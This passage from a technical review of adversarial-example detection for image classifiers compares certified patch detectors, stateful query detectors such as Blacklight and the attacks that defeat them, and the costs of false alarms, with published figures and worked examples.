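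The signatures themselves made detection slightly worse. Without them, the AUROC under PGD rose from 0.79 to 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and from about 0.81 to 0.86 on SVHN, and bypass rates fell by three to six points. This is plausibly because the attacker in step 4 uses part of the budget to imitate the signature, which leaves less for fooling the verifier, so the verifier trains on weaker attacks. The signatures did make the verifier more accurate on benign images.

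### The verifier as a robust classifier

Step 5 trains the verifier to recover the original class of an altered image, which is also the goal of training a robust classifier. The detector therefore compares an accurate but fragile network with a more robust but less accurate one. On CIFAR-10, the first classified 93% of benign images correctly and the second 86%.

The attacks started from the images that the classifier got right, about 93% of the total, and the detector stopped 43% of the attacks. The classifier and detector together therefore withstood this attack on at most 40% of images. By comparison, Mądry's 2017 network classified 45.8% of images correctly under 20-step PGD with the same budget, without rejecting any. The best current robust classifier reaches 73.7%.

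The verifier was at some disadvantage, since it learned from only half the training images and its network was narrower than Mądry's. But the attack on it was also easier to resist, because it had to reach one assigned class, while the attacks on the robust classifiers could use any wrong class. An attacker who tried all nine wrong classes against the verifier would succeed at least as often as the table shows, and probably more often.

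The pair isn't clearly better on benign images either. It rejects 5.5% of them, so it accepts and correctly classifies between 87% and 93%, compared with 87.3% for Mądry's network and 93.7% for the best current network.

### Proofs for small changes

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, built a certified detector by giving a classifier one extra class, $a$, for adversarial images. An image with the correct class $y$ counts as certified if, for every other class $k$,

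$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max\big(Z(x+\delta)_y - Z(x+\delta)_k,\;\; Z(x+\delta)_a - Z(x+\delta)_k\big) \ge 0 .$$

In words, either the correct class or the extra class always scores at least as high as any wrong one.

Checking every possible $\delta$ would take far too long, so the method uses interval bound propagation. It replaces each pixel value with the range the attacker can reach, then works out the range of every neuron layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes $2u - v$, where $u$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $v$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its value must lie between $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ and $1.2 - 0.1 = 1.1$. At the last layer, the method checks whether some weighted average of the two differences above stays at or above zero over all the ranges. If it does, the proof is complete, because the larger of two numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them.

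The ranges are usually too wide, because the method treats neurons as if they varied independently. If the next layer subtracts the example neuron from an exact copy of itself, the result is always 0, but the method allows anything from −0.6 to 0.6. These errors build up from layer to layer, so the proof can fail even when no attack on the image could succeed. Designers compensate by training the network to have narrow ranges, which makes it less accurate.

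Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, added several detection classes instead of one. They illustrate why with benign points in the middle of a line and adversarial points on both sides. A single linear boundary can cut off only one side, while two can cut off both. In their example, this reduced the error rate from about 34% to under 10%. The table shows their CIFAR-10 comparison.

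| Budget | Extra classes | Benign accuracy | Certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | None | 49.5% | 31.6% |
| 8/255 | One | 44.4% | 36.4% |
| 8/255 | Several | 43.3% | 38.6% |
| 16/255 | None | 31.0% | 21.9% |
| 16/255 | One | 33.6% | 32.1% |
| 16/255 | Several | 33.8% | 35.4% |

A slower verification method with tighter bounds raised the certified shares for several classes to 42.5% and 37.2%.

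Detection seems to help here, especially at the larger budget. But in the last row, 35.4% of images are certified, although the network classified only 33.8% correctly without any attack. A network that flagged every image as adversarial would also meet the condition for a certificate, so some of the certified images must trigger an alarm even when unaltered. Tramèr's definition counts such false alarms as errors, so the true shares under that definition are lower.

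The benign accuracy is also very low for CIFAR-10, where ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of images right. An owner who needs a proof may have to accept this, but it makes the network a poor choice for everyday use.

### Proofs for patches

Proofs work much better when the attacker can change only one small area. The usual method covers part of the image and checks whether the predicted class changes. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) used an early version on small images, and *PatchCensor* (2021) applied the idea to vision transformers.

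The designer chooses a set of masks such that any patch of the permitted size fits completely under at least one of them. The detector classifies the image unmasked and then under each mask, and flags the image if any masked prediction differs from the unmasked one.

Suppose the classifier gives a benign image the correct class $y$ under every mask. An attacker then adds a patch, and the classifier answers a wrong class $k$. One of the masks hides the whole patch. Under that mask, the altered image is identical to the benign one, so the classifier answers $y$, and the detector raises an alarm because the two answers differ. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system.

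The guarantee fails if the classifier misclassifies the benign image under some mask. Suppose it classifies a 50 km/h sign as 100 km/h when a mask hides one corner. An attacker can put the patch in that corner and adjust it until the classifier outputs "100" under all the other masks. The predictions then all agree, so the detector does not flag the image.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, tried to close this gap with HiCert, which also flags an image if the classifier's confidence under any mask is below a threshold $\tau$. If all the wrong answers for the masked benign image have confidence below $\tau$, any successful patch must produce either a disagreement or a low-confidence answer. *PatchGuard++* (2021) instead ignores disagreements unless the masked answer is confident, which reduces false alarms.

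The table shows ImageNet results for a 32-by-32-pixel patch, about 2% of the picture, with a classifier that correctly labels 82.5% of benign images. The last column counts images that are certified and raise no false alarm.

| Rule | Certified and correctly classified | Correctly classified benign images flagged | Certified, correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, $\tau = 0.8$ | 42.4% | 0.7% | 42.4% |
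| Any disagreement | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, $\tau = 0.5$ | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, $\tau = 0.8$ | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, $\tau = 0.9$ | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise the first column, where HiCert almost reaches the classifier's full accuracy, and argue that safety-critical systems should accept more alarms in exchange. That may be right at a checkpoint where staff inspect every flagged item, but HiCert flags nearly half of the correctly classified benign images at $\tau = 0.8$. In the last column, the plain disagreement rule is best. It protects 69.3% of images and reduces usable benign accuracy from 82.5% to 69.3%.

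These certificates are close to what attackers can do, unlike interval bounds. On ImageNet with this patch size, an attack succeeded on almost all the images that the disagreement rule could not certify. The guarantee assumes a single patch no larger than the stated size.

*CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes certified detection from certified recovery, in which the system must return the correct class despite the patch. With the same classifier and masks, detection provably certifies at least as many images as the standard recovery method. That method requires the correct class under every pair of masks. A pair can be the same mask twice, so every image that passes this test also passes the single-mask test for detection.

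*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attempts the harder task of returning the correct class for a patched image and certifying that particular answer. Certifying the answer requires up to four masks at a time. The system did both for 35.1% of ImageNet images with a 16-by-16-pixel patch. The disagreement rule, which only has to raise an alarm, certified 71.7% at that patch size in the HiCert experiments.

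### What would show that detection adds something

No trained detector has yet convincingly outperformed the best robust classifiers against small changes spread over the whole image. RADAR's scores are higher, but the attacks in its evaluation were too weak to support them.

A fair test would first measure the share of images that a strong robust classifier gets right under the best available attack. It would then add the detector and run an adaptive attack that has the same budget and can aim for any wrong class. The detector helps if the whole system is robust, by Tramèr's definition, on more images than the classifier alone, at a similar benign accuracy.

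Tramèr's theorem suggests that a believable detector result at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would lie between the best classifiers' scores at 8/255 and at 4/255. A higher score would more likely be due to a weak attack than to a breakthrough.

To evaluate the signature-guided detector, we need only one more measurement, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not report: how often the verifier gives the correct class under attack when used alone. If it is correct on more than 40% of attacked images, pairing it with the original classifier improves benign accuracy but makes the system less robust than the verifier alone.

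## How much do real attackers know, and is a partial detector useful?

A detector that fails against fully informed attackers may still be worth running if few real attackers are that well informed.

### The case for a secret detector

Most people who attack an online classifier see only its answers, because the owner keeps the parameters on a private server and doesn't have to reveal that a detector exists. On this view, adaptive attacks test a situation that rarely occurs, and results against oblivious attacks better indicate how a detector will perform in use.

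Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues designed a contest around this view in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (2025). They made the adversarial images on a public substitute model because many deployed systems are closed. Three of the four attacks in the final test were new to the contestants, but none was adapted to the detectors. They also point out that an owner can add a detector to an existing system as a separate module.

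Defenders add that attacks take more computation than checks, and that a flag can trigger human review. Suppose a detector catches 80% of attempts and the owner closes an account at the first flag. If the attempts are independent, an attacker's chance of getting five images through in a row is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%.

The attempts are not independent if the attacker can test images on a copy first. Images that fool a copy nearly always defeated one of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined, but rarely defeated the capsule network on MNIST. Secrets also leak through employees, product documents and published papers, and a detector's design is much harder to replace than a password.

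Some of these attacks also work on commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the attackers altered explicit images until their embeddings matched those of toys such as dolls, and two commercial classifiers of explicit images no longer flagged an image altered this way. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) found that attacks built on several detectors at once transferred well to other detectors, and that even severe image degradation did not fully remove their effect.

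### Evidence about real attackers

All of these attackers were researchers. There is much less evidence about criminals, and most of it comes from outside image classification. Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with industry, summed up their findings as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) takes this to mean that they could not identify anyone who had used gradients in a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the same group for the lack of such evidence in network intrusion.

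The closest thing to field data on images is a set of 100 real phishing pages that got past a security company's commercial detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) shows examples with a blurry logo and an odd background pattern. These changes are crude, and nobody can tell whether the attackers meant them to fool a machine. The set contains only pages that the detector handled poorly, so it does not show how often attackers try to fool a detector.

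Collections of "real-world" attacks can make the threat look larger than it is. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases, mainly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice. Those cases show that an attack is possible, but not that anyone wants to use it maliciously.

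Withholding gradients from attackers gives only limited protection, because they can try random changes and keep the ones that work, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes for malware. Simple edits may also be enough. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested image moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google without access to their parameters, and reports that simple image transformations break them. A detector tuned to fine gradient noise may miss a rotated or recoloured picture.

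### Detectors that watch a sequence of queries

An attacker who doesn't know the classifier's parameters often has to send it thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. A detector can look for these near-duplicates instead of judging each image alone. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a fast detector of this kind.

1. Round each pixel value to a multiple of 50, so that most tiny changes disappear.
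2. Write the image as one long row of values and slide a window of 20 values along it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and so gives 3,053 windows.
3. Combine each window with a secret random value, the salt, and compute a hash, a number that changes completely if any value in the window changes.
4. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
5. Flag the image if it shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

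A single value that changes after rounding affects only 20 of the 3,053 windows. On average, that replaces about a third of one hash in the fingerprint, so the two images still match. An attacker who knows the method but not the salt cannot predict which windows the fingerprint will include.

Blacklight detected five attacks on every run across four datasets, usually within two to seven queries, though one slower attack took 19 to 48. When the system rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false positive rate was below 0.1%. Storing a million fingerprints takes about 2 GB.

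The owner clears the stored fingerprints regularly, for instance once a day, and changes the salt. Li and colleagues calculated that an attacker who waited for the next reset after each rejection would need about three years. This assumes the attacker keeps sending similar images.

### How OARS learns from rejections

Each rejection tells the attacker that two images were too similar. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, built Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS) on this information. It modifies existing black-box attacks, such as NES, which estimates the gradient from $n$ noisy copies of an image:

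$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x+\sigma u_i,\,y)\,u_i .$$

The $u_i$ are random directions and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. With a small $\sigma$, the copies are nearly identical and Blacklight rejects them. With a larger $\sigma$, the copies are less alike but the estimate is coarser. OARS first sends test queries to find the smallest $\sigma$ at which enough copies get through. It then runs the attack with that value and replaces every rejected copy with a new random one. It tunes the step size the same way.

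The table shows the success rate against Blacklight and the average number of queries per successful attack. Without OARS, these attacks all had a 0% success rate.

| Attack with OARS | Output it needs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Probabilities | 99%, 1,540 queries | 100%, 10,551 queries |
| Square | Probabilities | 93%, 218 queries | 84%, 173 queries |
| SurFree | Class only | 81%, 145 queries | 93%, 1,006 queries |
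| HopSkipJump | Class only | 82%, 1,615 queries | 50%, 27,620 queries |
| Boundary | Class only | 98%, 3,302 queries | 38%, 4,262 queries |

Blacklight made attacks only slightly more expensive. NES needs about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. Online services charge $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the extra queries cost less than a dollar. The largest extra cost, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet, was about $18.

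A stricter matching rule raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Feng and colleagues also considered answering suspicious queries with random classes, which would hide the rejections. But an attacker could then get a wrong answer by sending the same unaltered picture twice.

### Adding the order of the outputs

A security camera also sends near-duplicates. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of successive camera stills. It flagged all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. Blacklight's low published false positive rate therefore holds only where benign users send pictures that differ from one another.

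Their June 2026 system first groups similar queries and then checks how the classifier's outputs change over time. In an attack, the probability of the original class tends to drift, because each query builds on earlier answers. For camera stills, Lee and colleagues expect it to vary without a pattern. The system applies the Ljung-Box test to a group of $m$ queries:

$$Q = m(m+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{m-k},$$

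where $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between outputs $k$ queries apart and $h$ is the longest gap considered. A large $Q$ means that earlier outputs help to predict later ones. The system flags a group of at least 15 similar queries if a $Q$ this large would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time.

The new system flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 benign ones. In a mixed stream based on ImageNet, benign images made up 6% of its flagged queries on average, compared with 42% for Blacklight. Lee and colleagues call these figures false positive rates, but each is a share of the flagged queries rather than of the benign ones, so it depends on how many attacks the stream contains.

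The system needed about 20 queries to detect an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, but some attacks need only a few. A benign sequence can also drift, for example when a car slowly approaches a camera.

Lee and colleagues report that OARS never beat the similarity check in 50,000 queries. They tried only the HopSkipJump and Boundary versions, on 20 images from each dataset. Neither version beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10 in their tests, although Feng and colleagues had succeeded 82% and 98% of the time, so Lee's attacks were probably weaker. Lee and colleagues also did not try to evade the output test, which an attacker could do by sending queries in random order or mixing in others to hide the drift.

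### Three systems that claimed complete robustness

Other designers had reported that OARS never succeeded against their systems. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, a 2026 study by Ali, Azad and colleagues at Birmingham City University, retested three of those systems. GWAD looks for typical patterns in how one query differs from the next. QPA links similar queries into graphs and looks for suspicious ones. AdvQDet compares embeddings from a version of CLIP trained to embed an image and its altered copies similarly.

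The new DazzlePatch attack relies on the fact that only the final image has to stay within the perturbation budget, so the queries that lead to it can look like anything.

1. Cut out the centre of the target image, for example 160 by 160 of its 224 by 224 pixels.
2. For every query, place this centre in a different photograph, so that the borders never repeat.
3. Use a standard black-box attack to alter the centre until the classifier gives a wrong answer.
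4. Keep going until the classifier is confident in the wrong answer.
5. Put the original borders back. If the image is still misclassified, the attack has succeeded.

The table shows success rates and the average share of queries flagged. The attacker sees the classifier's scores and could start again after each run with new random choices. An attack on an image counts as a success if any run succeeded.

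| System | Attack | Budget | Runs | Success | Queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | Square | 0.05 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| QPA | Square, many squares at once | 0.05 | 1 | 59.5% | 17.2% |
| QPA | DazzlePatch | 0.05 | 5 | 54.5% | 3.5% |
| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 0.05 | 1 | 21.0% | 40.6% |
| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 0.05 | 10 | 39.0% | 54.7% |
| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | Up to 0.09 | 22 | 75.5% | 53.0% |
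| AdvQDet with random cropping | DazzlePatch | Up to 0.09 | 22 | 49.0% | 68.0% |

GWAD and QPA had been tested mostly against attacks with $L_2$ budgets, and a standard attack with an $L_\infty$ budget defeated them. None of the three had been tested against repeated runs, which matter because every system has to clear its memory at some point. With a daily reset, 22 runs take about three weeks, far less than the three years estimated for Blacklight. AdvQDet still did fairly well at its original budget of 0.05, and the highest figure depends on a budget of 0.09, or about 23/255.

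Random cropping helped because it removes part of the changing borders and makes the queries look alike again. Ali and colleagues recommend that future evaluations report false alarms and include $L_\infty$ attacks, repeated runs, several budgets and an attack designed against the system.

False alarms may be AdvQDet's biggest problem. On German traffic signs, it wrongly flagged 91% of 30 km/h signs at one threshold and 32% at a stricter one. For 80 km/h signs, the figures were 99.5% and 73%. When AdvQDet flags an image, it returns the answer it stored for the most similar earlier image, so a false alarm could give a driver the wrong speed limit.

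All these systems detect the sequence of queries an attacker makes while searching for an adversarial image. If the attacker searches on a copy of the model and sends only the final image, there is no sequence to detect.

### Patches and the price of staying hidden

Someone who puts a sticker on a sign does not need access to the digital image. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs, made without access to the system's parameters, consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system on the road. A larger test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), found that published attacks worked every time against some functions of commercial systems but much less often than expected overall. One likely reason is that these systems store the locations of signs they detect, so an attack meant to hide a sign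 would have to work during the car's whole approach.

Patches tend to produce dense groups of strong activations in a network's first layers. Older detectors look for these groups with one fixed threshold, so an attacker can keep the activations just below it. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) uses many thresholds and looks at how the groups change between them.

1. Take the output of the first convolutional layer and add up its channels, which gives one activation for each position.
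2. For each of 20 thresholds, from 0 to 95% of the strongest activation, mark the positions that reach it.
3. Group neighbouring marked positions into clusters of at least four.
4. Record the number of marked positions, the number of clusters, the average distance within clusters and how much that distance varies.
5. Give the resulting 80 numbers to a small neural network, which decides whether the image contains a patch.

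Suppose the strongest activation is 10. A benign image might have scattered activations of 9, 7 and 6, while a patched image might have a block of nine positions with values between 8 and 10. At a threshold of 8, the benign image has only isolated points, and the patched image has one large cluster. At a threshold of 2, the two images may look much the same.

On test sets with equal numbers of benign and patched images, SpaNN was right at least 86.1% of the time when the patches fooled an object detector, and at least 96.6% when they fooled a classifier. It was trained only on images with one patch but worked as well on images with two or four. Themis, an older detector, did slightly better on ImageNet images with one patch (97.7% compared with 96.7%), but its accuracy fell to 64% with two.

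For the adaptive test, the attacker knows SpaNN and minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{object}}(p) + \gamma\, s(p),$$

where $p$ is the patch, $L_{\text{object}}$ is low when the object detector misses people, and $s$ is SpaNN's average score. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on staying hidden. As $\gamma$ rose, SpaNN caught fewer patches, but the share of images in which the patch worked fell even faster. Byrd Victorica and colleagues conclude that the detector is robust to this attacker.

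The trade-off is plausible, because a small patch probably needs strong activations to affect the output for the whole image. But thresholds and clusters have no useful gradient, and replacing them with a poor smooth approximation could produce the same result. The two curves are also averaged separately, whereas an attacker needs a patch to work and stay undetected on the same image, which only the undetected rate measures.

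### What false alarms and checks cost

If 10 million images arrive each day and the false positive rate is 1%, staff have to review about 100,000 benign images a day. At ten seconds each, this takes about 278 hours. As the earlier base-rate example showed, nearly all alarms are false when attacks are rare.

Human review suits content moderation, where a person can judge the picture directly even if the perturbation is invisible. It doesn't help a moving car. At 30 frames per second, a false positive rate of 0.1% means one false alarm every 33 seconds on average, though the alarms would probably come in bursts.

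An attacker can also trigger false alarms on purpose. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) altered harmless images, including plain noise, so that a commercial moderation model confidently labelled them objectionable. Enough such images could keep moderators too busy to review the ones that are actually objectionable.

Some detectors need less computation than others. Lee's system takes about 5 milliseconds per ImageNet query without a graphics processor, while the most accurate form of path tracing can take 195 times as long as classification. SpaNN takes longer with more thresholds, and slightly longer for benign images, which make up nearly all traffic. Using 10 thresholds instead of 20 reduces its accuracy only slightly.

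### The field data that would settle the question

Whether a detector pays for itself depends on a few quantities that an owner could measure. Let $p$ be the share of images that are attacks, $d$ the share of otherwise successful attacks that the detector stops, and $B$ the loss from one successful attack. Let $f$ be the false positive rate, $c$ the cost of a false alarm and $k$ the cost of running the detector on one image. When attacks are rare, the detector is worth running if

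$$p\,d\,B > f\,c + k .$$

If a share $a$ of attackers adapt to the detector, it stops a share $d = (1-a)\,d_0 + a\,d_1$ of all attacks, where $d_0$ is the share of oblivious attacks it stops and $d_1$ is the share of adaptive attacks it stops. Suppose $d_0$ is 95%, $d_1$ is 5%, the false positive rate is 1%, a review costs 10 cents and a check costs a hundredth of a cent. The table shows how large the loss from one attack must be for the detector to break even.

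| Attack frequency | Nobody adapts | Half adapt | Everyone adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $12 | $22 | $220 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,160 | $2,200 | $22,000 |

These inputs are invented, but they show that attack frequency can matter more than the attackers' skill. A detector that adaptive attacks defeat may be worth buying for a bank that checks identity photographs but not for a site that sorts holiday pictures, which is probably attacked less often.

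To measure how often attacks occur, the owner has to inspect a random sample of all images, because a log of flagged images omits the attacks that the detector missed. Although reviewers can't see a small perturbation, they can tell when the classifier's answer is wrong, and analysts can then separate attacks from ordinary mistakes. If 1 image in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of a million images would contain only about 100 attacks.

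Attackers' knowledge is hard to observe directly, but useful signs include runs of near-duplicate images before a successful attack, images that also fool public models, and a detection rate that falls in the months after the detector goes live. The detector's owner can also measure how long reviews take, count the reviewers' mistakes, and hire testers to send known attacks through the live system.

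A controlled trial would give the clearest answer. The owner could switch the detector on for a random half of accounts and compare the two halves' total losses, including losses from cruder methods. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found that attackers have options besides adversarial examples, so a detector that stops every altered image may only lead them to switch methods.
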